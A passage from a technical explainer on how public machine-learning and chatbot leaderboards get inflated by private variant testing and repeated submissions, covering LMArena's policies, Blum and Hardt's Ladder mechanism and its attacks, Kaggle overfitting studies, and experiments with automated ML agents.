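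We can roughly divide those 56 points using the operators' assumptions. The true scores have a variance of 20², or 400, and the noise from 3,000 votes has a variance of 6.3², or about 40. On average, about 51 points of the winner's lead (400/440 of it) are real and the other 5 are luck. The operators are therefore right that most of the gain in this example comes from choosing a better model. More votes would remove the 5 points, and the remaining 51 would correctly describe the model the company released.

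This answer is good enough for someone choosing a model to use, but less satisfactory for someone who reads the ranking as evidence of which company builds better models. In another of the researchers' simulations, a company whose models were weaker on average overtook a stronger rival because it could pick from several variants while the rival submitted only one. Each published model's score may be nearly correct, but the comparison between companies partly measures how many attempts each one made.

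A better score on the site also means only that voters preferred the answers. In April 2025 the operators said that the Llama 4 model on their leaderboard was a version customised for human preference, and that Meta should have made this clearer. They then added the publicly available version as a separate entry, according to the statement quoted by Willison (2025). The first score was therefore for a different model from the one readers could download.

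### The questions that come with the votes

Private testing also gives a company the questions that visitors ask. When Singh and colleagues increased their private variants from one to three, their share of the site's questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. These questions are useful because some recur word for word, as 7.3% of those from December 2024 did in January 2025.

To test whether training on Arena data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a small model, replacing 0%, 30% and 70% of the usual training examples with examples from the site. They tested the versions on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions taken from the site, with another language model as the judge. The three versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of their comparisons against Llama-3.1-8B, respectively. The improvement did not carry over to MMLU, a general knowledge test, where they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and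 65.9%.

Arena objected that a fixed set of questions with an automatic judge does not represent its live votes. The objection is fair regarding the size of the effect, which could be smaller with human voters. The experiment still shows that a model can improve on the kind of question asked on the site without improving on another test. This gain does not come from luck, and new votes on similar questions would not remove it.

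### The rules in 2026

Singh and colleagues proposed that the site publish every private score permanently and limit each provider to a few variants at a time, such as three. The operators adopted neither proposal. In its policy of 27 May 2025, LMArena (2025) said that all providers could test multiple variants before release. If a provider had tested more than ten in parallel, the site would mark the score as "provisional" until the released model had received 2,000 new votes.

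The operators later extended the warning to smaller numbers of variants. The 18 September 2025 entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* introduced a "preliminary" label for every model that a provider had first tested anonymously.

The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated on 30 April 2026, are as follows:

- Providers may test several variants of an unreleased model, as far as the site's capacity allows. The policy sets no fixed number.
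- The site collects at least 1,000 votes for each variant, unless the provider withdraws it, and shares the result only with the provider.
- After release, the score remains preliminary until the model has received "enough fresh votes".
- A provider cannot stop the test of a publicly available model once it has begun, and the site publishes the score.
- A provider that launches a model on the site before its general release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical.

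Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version of the same policy, has the same rules on private variants. The requirement for identical versions addresses the problem with Llama 4. The ban on stopping a test prevents a provider from withdrawing a poor score, but only for models already public.

Fresh votes reduce the luck in a score, but the size of the reduction depends on whether the old votes still count. Suppose a model's score is 14 points too high after 3,000 private votes. If the site adds 2,000 fresh votes and keeps the old ones, the excess falls only to about 14 × 3,000/5,000, or 8 points. If it counts only the fresh votes, the excess disappears. The policy does not specify which method applies. In July 2026, Arena recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four of its leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, but it gave no reason.

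### How many hidden attempts a lead can survive

Companies do not have to disclose how many variants they tested, so outsiders cannot simply correct a score for selection. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, instead calculate how many hidden attempts it would take to make a model's lead over a given rival unconvincing.

They start with the lead divided by its standard error. At the usual 5% level, a single attempt needs a lead of about 1.64 standard errors. If the company may have tried 27 variants, the number Singh and colleagues found for Meta, the threshold rises to about 2.90 under a correction that assumes nothing about how similar the variants were. Similar variants need a smaller correction, for the same reason that they gain less from selection. In Yang and Chen's examples, 27 related variants count as 5 to 19 independent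 ones, depending on their correlation.

Outsiders cannot observe that correlation, and it can be lower than it seems. Yang and Chen compared five versions of a small language model on two tests, MMLU, with 14,042 questions, and GSM8K, with 1,319. The versions' results had a correlation of 0.90 across all the questions. But if a leaderboard weights the two tests equally, about 91% of the random variation in its scores comes from GSM8K, because a shorter test is noisier. The versions differed more on GSM8K, and the correlation between their combined scores was only 0.46. Picking the best version could therefore raise the reported score more than the similarity of their answers suggests.

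Yang and Chen applied the method to 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average score on six fixed tests. In 391 pairs, the higher model's lead was too small to be convincing even if its maker had tried only one version. The typical lead was about a sixth of a standard error. Of the other three leads, the third-ranked model's was no longer convincing if its maker had tried three versions, and the top model's was convincing only if the hidden versions were very similar.

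The method compares one model with one rival and assumes that the company fixed its set of variants before seeing any scores. It does not cover a company that uses the leaderboard's results to build its next variant, as the ImageNet organisers feared Baidu had done.

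## Random submissions and the Ladder: how a public score inflates and how to limit it

The arithmetic for Baidu's 200 entries assumed that the team had finished them all before seeing any score, which contestants rarely do. Blum and Hardt (2015) showed in *The Ladder* that a contestant can climb a public leaderboard using only random guesses, by combining earlier entries according to their scores. They also designed a leaderboard that reveals less, and proved a limit on how far its scores can differ from true performance.

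### The guarantee for entries fixed in advance

Suppose an organiser scores k entries on n public rows, and the loss on each row lies between 0 and 1. As before, L_S(f) is an entry's average loss on those rows and L_D(f) its average loss on the whole population. Hoeffding's inequality says that for a single entry, the two differ by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). The union bound says that the chance of at least one failure among k entries is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. Together they give:

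P(|L_S(f) − L_D(f)| > ε for at least one entry) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

With 4,000 rows and a 5% chance of failure, ε is 2.1 percentage points for one entry, 3.5 points for 400 entries and 4.7 points for a million. It grows this slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of entries.

The formula does not cover a contestant who uses the first 400 scores to write entry 401, because that entry depends on the public rows. Its score may still be accurate, but there is no guarantee that it is.

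### A majority vote of random guesses

Blum and Hardt's contestant knows nothing about the task, which has yes-or-no answers in equal numbers. The procedure has three steps:

1. Submit k files of random answers.
2. Keep the files that got more than half of the public rows right.
3. For each row, submit the answer that most of the kept files give.

The normal approximation shows what happens with 400 files and 4,000 public rows:

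- The accuracy of a random file varies around 50% with a standard error of √(0.25/4,000), or 0.79 points.
- About 200 files score above 50%. The upper half of a normal distribution lies on average 0.80 standard errors above the middle, so the kept files average 50.63%.
- On a given public row, the number of kept files with the right answer therefore averages 101.3 out of 200, with a standard deviation of 7.1.
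- The majority is right when that number exceeds 100, which happens about 57% of the time.

The combined file scores about 57% on the public rows and 50% on the other rows, because the reported scores contained no information about the other rows' labels. Blum and Hardt simulated a contest with 12,000 test rows, 4,000 of them public. The contestant did not need to know which rows were public.

The table compares this with picking the best single random file, for 4,000 public rows. The last column is the highest score the guarantee above allows for a random entry, with a 5% chance of failure.

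| Random files submitted | Best single file | Majority vote | Limit for entries fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 57.1% | 53.5% |
| 1,600 | 52.7% | 63.9% | 53.7% |

The gain from the vote grows roughly as √(k/n), so quadrupling the number of submissions doubles it. Blum and Hardt stated this rate, and Hardt (2017) proved it in *Climbing a shaky ladder*.

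A contestant can do better by reversing every answer in the files that scored below half and adding those files to the vote. That raises the vote from 57% to about 60%. Zheng (2015) tried this version on 1,000 rows in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, and the public score climbed from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions.

Rounding the scores does little to stop the attack, which works if the reported scores are accurate to within about 1/√n. For 4,000 rows that is 1.6 percentage points, and Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, which is much finer. A limit on submissions is more effective, since 400 files take 80 days at five a day. The vote never establishes any single label for certain, whereas the AUC in Whitehill's four-row example reveals all four labels at once.

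### Two ordinary models instead of random guesses

A 57% score on a coin flip is of little use to a contestant, so Hardt adapted the method to start from two reasonable sets of predictions. Each submission takes the prediction for every row from one set or the other at random. The contestant keeps the submissions that score better than the average of the two sets, then takes each row's final prediction from the set that most of the kept submissions used for that row.

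Hardt illustrated this with the Heritage Health Prize, a $3 million Kaggle contest that ran from April 2011 to April 2013, in which contestants predicted how long patients would spend in hospital. The test set had 70,943 rows, and 30% of them were used for the public leaderboard. Hardt estimated that about 700 submissions, close to the 671 that one team made, could have lowered a contestant's error score from 0.462 to 0.452 and moved them from 146th place to sixth on that leaderboard, without any progress on the actual problem.

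The ranks are only a rough illustration. Hardt did not have the contest's labels and invented some that would roughly match two scores Kaggle had published, as the notebook *The Leaderboard Problem* explains. Predicting zero for everybody scored 0.522, which is the square root of an average, but the code mistakenly uses it as the average. About 9% of the simulated patients therefore go to hospital, instead of the about 18% that the published scores imply under the same model.

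The two starting sets also make the method look more effective than it would be with real models. Hardt created them by adding separate random noise to the invented answers, so their errors were largely independent. Real models tend to make similar errors, which leaves less to gain by choosing between them.

### How the Ladder works

Blum and Hardt's remedy starts by asking less of a leaderboard. Earlier work had shown that, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve efficiently, no practical method can keep every score accurate for many more than n² entries chosen in response to earlier scores. But a leaderboard needs to show only how good a team's best entry is. Blum and Hardt therefore define the leaderboard error as the largest gap, at any point in the contest, between the reported score and the true loss of the best entry so far:

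leaderboard error = max over t ≤ k of | min over i ≤ t of L_D(f_i) − R_t |

Here R_t is the score on display after submission t. The Ladder controls this error as follows:

1. The organiser chooses a margin η, such as 0.01.
2. For each submission, the server calculates the loss on the public rows.
3. If the loss is lower than the score on display by more than η, the server displays the new loss, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
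4. Otherwise the display does not change, and the contestant learns only that the entry was not clearly better.

The invented contestant below makes five submissions under a margin of 0.01.

| Submission | Error on public rows | Ordinary leaderboard | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3042 | 0.3042 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.2968 | 0.2968 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.2885 | 0.2885 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.2931 | 0.2931 | 0.29 |
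| 5 | 0.2790 | 0.2790 | 0.28 |

The second submission is better than the first, but not by enough to change the public score. The contestant also can't tell whether the fourth was slightly or much worse than the third.

This makes the majority vote much less effective. Each new best score is harder for later random files to beat. Even with no margin, only six or seven of 400 random files would be expected to set a new best, so the contestant has a handful of useful files to combine instead of 200.

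### Counting the possible histories

The proof of the Ladder's error bound makes the union bound work even when a contestant chooses entries based on earlier scores. Suppose the contestant follows some rule that picks the next entry from the scores so far. The first entry is then fixed, the second depends on the first reported score, and so on. All the entries the contestant might submit form a tree, which branches wherever the server could report different scores. The tree is fixed before the test rows are drawn, so the union bound applies to all the entries in it.

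An ordinary leaderboard makes the tree of possible submissions too large for a useful union bound. With 4,000 public rows, each submission can receive any of 4,001 scores, so the 400th entry could be any one of 4,001³⁹⁹, depending on the earlier scores. That number has more than 1,400 digits.

Under the Ladder, the displayed score can change only about 1/η times, because each change lowers it by roughly η or more and it cannot go below zero. To describe a contestant's whole history, it is enough to list when the score changed and what it changed to. Blum and Hardt show that this list takes at most

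B = (1/η + 2) · log₂(4t/η)

bits after t submissions, so the tree contains at most 2^B entries. For 400 submissions and a margin of 0.07, B is about 236 bits, compared with about 4,800 for the ordinary leaderboard.

The total error is at most ε + η, where ε comes from the union bound. A larger margin makes the tree smaller, which reduces ε, but it also makes the displayed score coarser. The best compromise makes both terms about equally large and gives an error of at most a constant times

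(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

The Ladder's error bound depends on the number of submissions only through its logarithm, whereas the error from the majority vote grows with its square root. This is the result's main achievement, but the guarantee is weak for a contest of ordinary size. With 4,000 rows, 400 submissions and a 5% chance of failure, the best margin is about 0.07 and the bound is about 21 points, while the majority vote gains only 7 points on an ordinary leaderboard. The Ladder does much better than its bound against this attack, but the proof doesn't rule out a stronger one.

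The proof also needs the contestant's rule to be fixed before the test rows are drawn, a condition that *the ladder mechanism for ml competitions* (2025) emphasises. The rule can be arbitrarily complicated, provided its only information about the labels comes from the reported scores. The guarantee does not cover a contestant who has found some of the labels on a website, as BestPetting did.

Blum and Hardt also proved that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below a constant times √(log k / n), even when contestants fix all their entries in advance. Their proof uses k entries, one slightly better than a coin flip and the rest equivalent to coin flips. If the advantage is smaller than this limit, n rows are too few to reliably identify the better entry.

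### A margin that sets itself

An organiser can't easily choose one margin that suits a whole contest, because early entries improve by whole points and late ones by hundredths. Blum and Hardt therefore gave a second version of the Ladder that doesn't need a preset margin. It compares the new entry with the best previous one on each of the n test rows and calculates s, the standard deviation of the differences in loss. The server reports the new score, rounded to the nearest 1/n, only if the improvement is larger than s/√n.

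When each answer is either right or wrong, this means the new entry must have a net gain of more than about √d correct rows, where d is the number of rows that exactly one of the two entries gets right.

- If it corrects 100 rows and spoils 60, it gains 40. Since √160 is about 12.6, the server reports the new score.
- If it corrects 70 and spoils 60, it gains 10. Since √130 is about 11.4, the display stays as it was.

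An equally good entry would pass this test by luck roughly 15% of the time. Blum and Hardt call their use of the test mainly heuristic because they do not correct for repeated testing and because the entries depend on earlier scores. They simulated a majority vote adapted to this version, and its score rose no higher than the expected best score among k random files.

Zheng found a better attack. The contestant starts with a file that contains as many 1s as 0s, and in each submission swaps one 1 with one 0. Successive files differ in only two rows, so the server reports an improvement only if the new file gains more than √2 (about 1.4) correct rows. If both swapped answers were wrong, the new file gains two and the server reports the improvement. Changing one answer at a time would fail, because the threshold would be √1 and a gain of one row does not exceed it.

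With a random starting file, about a quarter of the exchanges succeed. On 4,000 rows, 400 submissions would gain about 200 correct rows and reach 55% accuracy, and 1,600 submissions would reach 70%. On an ordinary leaderboard, the majority vote reaches only 64% with 1,600 submissions. These figures assume that every row is public or that the contestant knows which rows are. If only a third were public and the contestant could not tell which, eight in nine exchanges would involve at least one private row, and the attack would be much slower.

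### A replay of the Photo Quality contest

A leaderboard that withholds scores could also distort an honest contest. To check, Blum and Hardt obtained the submissions to Photo Quality Prediction, a Kaggle contest with 200 teams and 12,000 test rows, 3,600 of them public. They ran the 1,785 valid submissions through the self-adjusting Ladder and recalculated both leaderboards.

The rankings barely changed. In the public top ten, the fifth-placed submission fell to seventh and the two behind it each moved up a place. In the private top ten, the sixth and eighth swapped places.

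Changes of this size were well within the noise. Blum and Hardt compared the public leader with each of the next nine submissions on the private rows. After they corrected for multiple comparisons, only the submissions in eighth and ninth place differed significantly from the leader.

The replay is good evidence that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking. It doesn't test whether the Ladder prevents inflation, because the public scores in this contest weren't inflated. The leading submissions did slightly worse on the public rows than on the private ones, probably because the public split happened to contain more difficult photos. The contestants had also chosen their entries after seeing Kaggle's ordinary scores, so the replay can't show how they would have worked with less feedback.

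Blum and Hardt suggest that public scores may inflate little in honest contests, because a contestant who uses the score only to check whether the latest entry is well ahead of the previous best is in effect applying the Ladder voluntarily. Roelofs and colleagues studied how much inflation occurs in practice, using the records of more than a hundred Kaggle contests.

### Too little feedback, too many accounts

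Zheng agrees that an organiser needs something like the Ladder to stop contestants from manipulating a public leaderboard. Even a leaderboard that hides all scores and shows only exact ranks can be manipulated. A contestant with two accounts can change one answer at a time, see which account ranks higher, and continue until every answer is right. An organiser must therefore allow ties between entries that are not equal.

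Zheng also simplified the Ladder so that the server only has to show the best score so far, rounded to the nearest η. The rounding already works as a margin because the displayed score is always a multiple of η.

The Ladder hides the small differences in score that decide most contests. Zheng estimates that an organiser needs about a million labelled rows to keep the leaderboard accurate to one percentage point, but this leaves out constants and logarithms. Zheng's full inequality, with 1,000 submissions and a 5% chance of failure, requires about 22 million. Few organisers have that many, and Zheng asks whether those who do should instead add them to the training set, where they would help contestants build better models. On this view the Ladder's drawbacks may outweigh its benefits, though Zheng adds that it may work better in practice than the bound suggests.

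Multiple accounts also weaken the Ladder. Zheng extended the proof to a contestant with M accounts and found that the bound grows with the cube root of M. Thirty accounts, the number Baidu used on the ImageNet server, would roughly triple it. If a contestant opens a new account for each submission, the Ladder shows every score and behaves like an ordinary leaderboard. Blum and Hardt had anticipated the problem and proposed running a separate Ladder for each rank instead of each team. To take a place, a new entry must then beat the current holder by the margin, whichever account it comes from.

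### Adding noise to the scores

Hardt narrowed the gap between the Ladder's error and the theoretical minimum with a version called the Shaky Ladder, in which the server adds random noise to the comparison and to any score it reports. The proof relies on differential privacy, the technique that Narayanan and colleagues considered for protecting the users in a published network. If no single label has much effect on what the server reports, a contestant's later entries cannot depend much on the particular labels in the test set.

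The table shows how fast each error shrinks as the public split grows. It omits constants and logarithms, so it is useful only for comparing the rows.

| Leaderboard | Rate | 4,000 rows | 1,000,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder | 1/n^(1/3) | 6.3 points | 1.0 point |
| Shaky Ladder | 1/n^0.4 | 3.6 points | 0.4 points |
| Theoretical minimum | 1/n^(1/2) | 1.6 points | 0.1 points |

Hardt also proved that a leaderboard cannot beat the original Ladder's rate of 1/n^(1/3) if every new score it reports is very close to the actual public score, even if it adds a little randomness. The proof leads to an attack for contestants who already know the answers to some easy rows. They get these wrong on purpose at first and correct a few with every new random file. Each entry then beats the previous one, so the Ladder keeps reporting new scores that they can use for the majority vote.

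In Hardt's simulations, adding noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n to the scores mostly neutralised the majority vote. Hardt calls this small relative to n, but with 4,000 rows it amounts to 4.7 percentage points, which is too much for any contest to rank its leading teams by score.

Hardt conjectured that a leaderboard could reach the theoretical minimum but left the question open. Finding such a leaderboard would be hard, because any improvement on the Shaky Ladder would also improve the best known methods for answering arbitrary questions about a data set when each question depends on earlier answers. Researchers had made little progress on that broader problem for years.

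The worst-case inflation is smaller when a task has many possible answers. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that for k submissions scored on n examples with m categories, the largest possible inflation is, up to logarithmic factors, the greater of √(k/(mn)) and k/n. For the 200 submissions Baidu made on 100,000 images, the worst case in a yes-or-no task would be roughly √(k/n), or 4.5 points. With 1,000 categories, the new bound is about half a point with a logarithmic factor included, though constants could change either figure. That is still more than Baidu's lead of 0.22 points over Google, so the bound does not show whether that lead was real.

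### Use in biomedical contests

The DREAM Challenges, a series of biomedical contests whose test sets are often tiny, have used the Ladder. In *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) found that the Ladder can overfit badly on small samples when a contestant changes an entry step by step. They proposed LadderBoot, which replaces the exact score with one calculated from a random resample of the test rows. Hardt noted that the added noise can help in practice but that the method has no better theoretical guarantee than the Ladder. LadderBoot's designers still recommend limiting submissions.

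A modified LadderBoot ran in a contest on predicting how strongly drug compounds bind to kinases, a family of proteins. According to *Crowdsourced mapping of unexplored target space of kinase inhibitors* (2021), teams could submit once a day for 60 days in one of the rounds. For each entry, the server:

1. Drew 10,000 random resamples of the test data and scored both the new entry and the team's previous one on each.
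2. Calculated from these a Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the data favour one entry over the other.
3. Reported a new score only if the factor was above 3.

If one reads the factor as odds, the new entry had to come out ahead in about three-quarters of the resamples, a lower bar than in Blum and Hardt's self-adjusting version, which corresponds to about 84%. LadderBoot protected only the practice leaderboard, because the organisers ranked the teams in a later round on 394 new measurements, with two submissions per team. Sage Bionetworks, a non-profit that hosts the contests, maintains the free *challengescoring* package, which implements this scoring method.

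Another DREAM contest, on leukaemia, used a different protection. It had only 100 test patients, and the organisers needed all of them for the final ranking, so they could not set any aside as a private split. *A Crowdsourcing Approach to Developing and Assessing Prediction Algorithms for AML Prognosis* describes how they accepted one submission a week and scored each on a new random selection of about 75 patients. The change of patients alone would typically move an accuracy near 50% by about 3 points, which hides small differences between entries. But every patient still counted in about three-quarters of the weekly scores, so a patient's label could still influence later entries.

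*A community effort to optimize sequence-based deep learning models of gene regulation* describes a 2022 contest in which teams could submit 20 times a week for six weeks, or 120 times in all. With more data, the organisers went back to an ordinary split, using 13% of the test data for the public leaderboard and the remaining 87% for the final ranking.

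## What 120 Kaggle contests show about overfitting to the public score

A contestant can inflate a public score with random guesses, but this doesn't help them win on Kaggle because the private rows decide the ranking. Most contestants use the public score to build better models. Roelofs and colleagues used Kaggle's records to measure how much this inflates public scores, and found very little inflation. Recent experiments with automated agents mostly found the same when the agent sees only scores and the test set is large. Inflation is worse when the test set is small or the agent can reach the labels.

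### How the study compared the two scores

Kaggle publishes the scores of past submissions in a database called Meta Kaggle. Roelofs and colleagues took the classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions before the deadline and dropped those whose scoring rule was used in fewer than ten contests. That left 120 contests: 40 scored by AUC, 34 by accuracy, 29 by two forms of log-loss, and 17 by mean average precision, which rewards putting the right answer near the top of a short list.

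The researchers measured adaptive overfitting as the gap between an entry's public and private scores, since contestants could adapt only to the public rows. Contestants did have the inputs of the private rows and could have trained on them without labels, but the researchers assumed this had little effect.

The researchers looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by accuracy, because the score and the number of rows are enough to calculate how much two scores should differ by chance. The same calculation for other scoring rules would require the loss on each row, which Meta Kaggle does not include.

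### From all entries to the leading ones

For each accuracy contest, the researchers plotted every submission's private accuracy against its public accuracy. If contestants had overfitted heavily, the points would follow the diagonal at first and then flatten out, because public accuracy would keep rising after private accuracy stopped. In 33 of the 34 contests, the fitted line lay close to the diagonal. One of these, a contest on predicting voting outcomes, had 35,247 submissions and about 249,000 public rows. By the square-root rule for random submissions, a single contestant combining that many could have raised their public accuracy by about eight percentage points.

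A few overfitted leaders could go unnoticed among thousands of points, so the researchers repeated the plots for the 10% of submissions with the highest public accuracy. Of the four contests with the most submissions, which they describe in detail, two still had a line that followed the diagonal. In a contest on insurance purchases run by Allstate, public accuracy was about one percentage point higher than private accuracy, which was around 55%. In a speech recognition contest, private accuracy was higher by about as much.

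Part of the Allstate gap would exist even if nobody had adapted their entries to the public score, because choosing entries for their public accuracy also favours lucky ones. With 59,657 public rows, an accuracy of 55% has a standard error of 0.20 points. If the errors of many equally good entries were independent, the top tenth would score about 1.75 standard errors, or 0.36 points, too high on average. This selection effect therefore explains at most about a third of the gap.

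### Comparison with a random split

The researchers also calculated a p-value for the gap between an entry's public and private accuracy. This is the probability of a gap at least as large if all the rows, with the entry's total number of mistakes unchanged, were divided at random into public and private parts of the same sizes.

For an entry with 55% accuracy in the Allstate contest, the difference between its public and private scores has a standard error of 0.24 points. A gap of at least one point would occur by chance about once in 25,000 splits. In the speech recognition contest, with only 3,171 public rows, an entry with the same accuracy would show a gap that large in about a quarter of all splits.

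If chance were the only cause, p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Most of the four large contests had too many small ones. The top 10% of submissions had the smallest p-values, and each team's first submission had the largest. We would expect this order from adaptation, since a first submission cannot have used any earlier score.

Roelofs and colleagues give two reasons not to read much into the small p-values. First, the calculation treats every submission as if it had its own random split, but all of them share one, so if the public rows happen to suit a popular method, hundreds of similar entries will have small p-values together. Second, in a test set of nearly 200,000 rows, even a tiny systematic difference is statistically significant. Both objections are sound, but they do not rule out mild overfitting, and the researchers accept that it probably occurred in some contests.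 Among the leading entries, the effect was typically less than one percentage point.

### Five contests with large gaps

The researchers then averaged the gap between public and private accuracy over each contest's submissions. Most averages lay between −2 and +2 points and were spread evenly around zero, whereas widespread overfitting would have made most of them positive. Five contests had larger positive gaps.

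| Contest | Likely source of the gap |
|---|---|
| TAU Robot Surface Detection | The split was not random, as its organisers confirmed |
| No. 3641, on brain recordings | About 4,000 test rows from only seven people |
| No. 12681 | 90 public rows |
| No. 12349 | 209 private rows |
| No. 5903 | 100 private rows |

In the contest on brain recordings, rows from the same person were similar, so the test set contained much less information than 4,000 independent rows would. With 90 public rows, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4.2 points, so large gaps between public and private scores are likely even without overfitting.

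Excluding these contests leaves out the small test sets, which are the easiest to overfit and, the researchers note, make it easier for contestants to work out which rows are public. But in the contests with large gaps between public and private scores, the gap shrank among the best submissions, which should have adapted most. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum, though they want broader evidence before firmly recommending it. The ARC Prize, a contest on abstract puzzles, falls far below that, with a hidden set of 100 tasks.

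The 86 contests with other scoring rules showed a similar pattern, and the largest gaps were again mostly in contests with unusual splits. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a later survey of the platform, lists the contests with the largest average differences between public and private scores. In one of them, on brain tumours, the two scores were on different scales.

### New images for two old benchmarks

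Benchmarks without a private split need another check for overfitting, such as new test data. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, but the models ranked in almost the same order.

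The better models also lost less accuracy. On the fitted line for ImageNet, a model with 70% accuracy on the old images scores 57.5% on the new ones, and a model with 80% scores 68.6%. If years of reusing the test set had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder images, and they could recover the old scores almost exactly by choosing the easiest candidate images. The ImageNet evidence is weaker than Kaggle's because the new images differ from the old ones in unknown ways. It also can't settle Baidu's 0.22-point lead over Google, because 10,000 new images measure accuracy only to within about one point.

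### Why there was so little overfitting

Blum and Hardt's explanation is that contestants mostly use the score to confirm clear improvements, as if they were applying the Ladder to themselves. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) support part of this in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, where agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus developed models for eight tasks. In some runs the agents received a score for each model, and in others they received only one bit, which showed whether the model beat the best so far. The agents with one bit did as well or slightly better on data they had never used, so the exact score was of little use to them, at least for finding a good model.

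Revealing only one bit per submission also limits how much can leak. If seven of 50 submissions are improvements, the first is always one of them, and the other six can fall among the remaining 49 in about 14 million ways, or 24 bits. With 5,000 test rows, this guarantees with 95% confidence that the scores of the successive best models are within 4.7 points of their true performance. The actual gaps on the five classification tasks were between 0 and 1.9 points.

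The explanation is less convincing when a leaderboard reports many criteria, because an entry can be the best in many different ways. Allouah and Duchi (2026) proved in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that if the number of criteria is fixed, the number of test rows needed in the worst case grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, k. If the number of criteria grows like log k, the number of rows needed grows like √k.

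They also used a version of the majority vote to attack four language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten criteria. Each submission answered every question with one of two language models, chosen at random. In one setting, the leaderboard reported an entry's scores on all the criteria unless an earlier entry had a better overall score however the criteria were weighted. In the other, it reported an entry's average score only if it set a new record. The table gives the average results for the four benchmarks.

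| Feedback | Gap between reused and fresh test data (90th percentile) | Attacks that came first only on the reused data |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on each task | 8.4 points | 95% |
| New records only | 4.1 points | 49% |

The attacker submitted up to 32,768 times, far more than an ordinary team would. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in normal development.

A second explanation is that contestants' models make similar mistakes. Mania, Miller and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) and found that two models were on average both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. Models with the same accuracies but independent mistakes would match on 62%. Choosing between similar models adds little to the score, as in the arithmetic for Baidu's 200 entries. If the models are fixed in advance, their similarity roughly quadruples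 the number that researchers can test on 50,000 images while keeping every score within one point of the truth. For entries that respond to earlier scores, the argument also requires similarity among all the models a contestant might have submitted, which is much harder to check.

Bertran and colleagues favour a third explanation, that good methods are easy to describe. They summarised what an agent had learned in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words), too few to record the quirks of thousands of test rows. They gave the summary to a new agent that otherwise had only the training data. At 38 of 41 stages, the new agent's model came within 5% of the original's score or beat it.

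All three explanations may be partly right. But none of these experiments used the Kaggle submissions, so they show why the 2019 result is plausible but do not establish its cause.

### What the comparison leaves out

A static leak, like the leaked column in the earlier example, raises the public and private scores equally, so comparing the two scores cannot reveal it. The 2019 result is therefore not evidence that the 120 contests were free of static leaks. Sculley and colleagues write that they were "deeply surprised" by how little overfitting there was, and conclude that leakage deserves at least as much attention as overfitting.

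Roelofs and colleagues also suggest that common practices such as limiting the reuse of test data may not make machine learning more reliable. Their evidence does not establish this, because the contests limited daily submissions. The results show little overfitting under those limits, but provide little evidence of what would have happened without them. The study also left out regression contests, in which entries predict a number instead of a category.

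Small gaps can still change a ranking if only some teams overfit. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. For each of eight kinds of model per benchmark, they tried 30 random settings (such as the learning rate) and chose the best either on separate validation data or on the test set. They repeated this 30 times.

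Choosing settings by their test-set scores raised accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on a small language benchmark. In 35 of the 40 combinations, the gain was smaller than the normal variation between runs. When every model had this advantage, only two pairs of neighbouring models swapped places. When only one model had it, that model moved up the ranking in 18 of the 40 combinations. A ranking can therefore stay nearly the same when all teams share a fault, but change when only a few have it. The settings were drawn at random, regardless of earlier scores, so the experiment measures the effect of lucky selection and not of a search guided by the scores.

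### Automated agents that submit many times

An agent can try far more models than a person, so the 2019 result may not apply to agents. In the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, agents that received ordinary scores ran for up to several hundred rounds, adapting to the validation score throughout. Their scores on the validation data and on the untouched data still stayed close on all eight tasks. The validation sets were large, with at least 5,000 examples each.

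In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 30 past Kaggle contests for 72 hours. Earlier work had found that such agents got worse with time and attributed this to overfitting. The researchers reproduced the decline when agents scored their own models on data splits they had chosen. On average, the agents beat 56.8% of human entries after 24 hours and 56.3% after 72.

With a fixed split whose labels the agents could not see, the figures were 71.8% and 76.0%. The agents then did almost equally well whether their final entry was chosen by its score on the data that had guided the search or by its score on unused data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came from noisy and inconsistent scoring, including bugs that produced perfect scores. They add that true overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

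Agents do not always choose their best entry to submit. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared the entry with the best validation score to the one that scored best on the hidden test. The gap was 6.8 percentile points when an agent made many independent attempts and 1.9 points when it worked in one long session. Part of this is unavoidable, because the entry that did best on the test was partly lucky. DrivenData's *AI Agents in Data Science Competitions* reports that agents in real contests on its platform often chose a final entry that ranked below one of their earlier versions.

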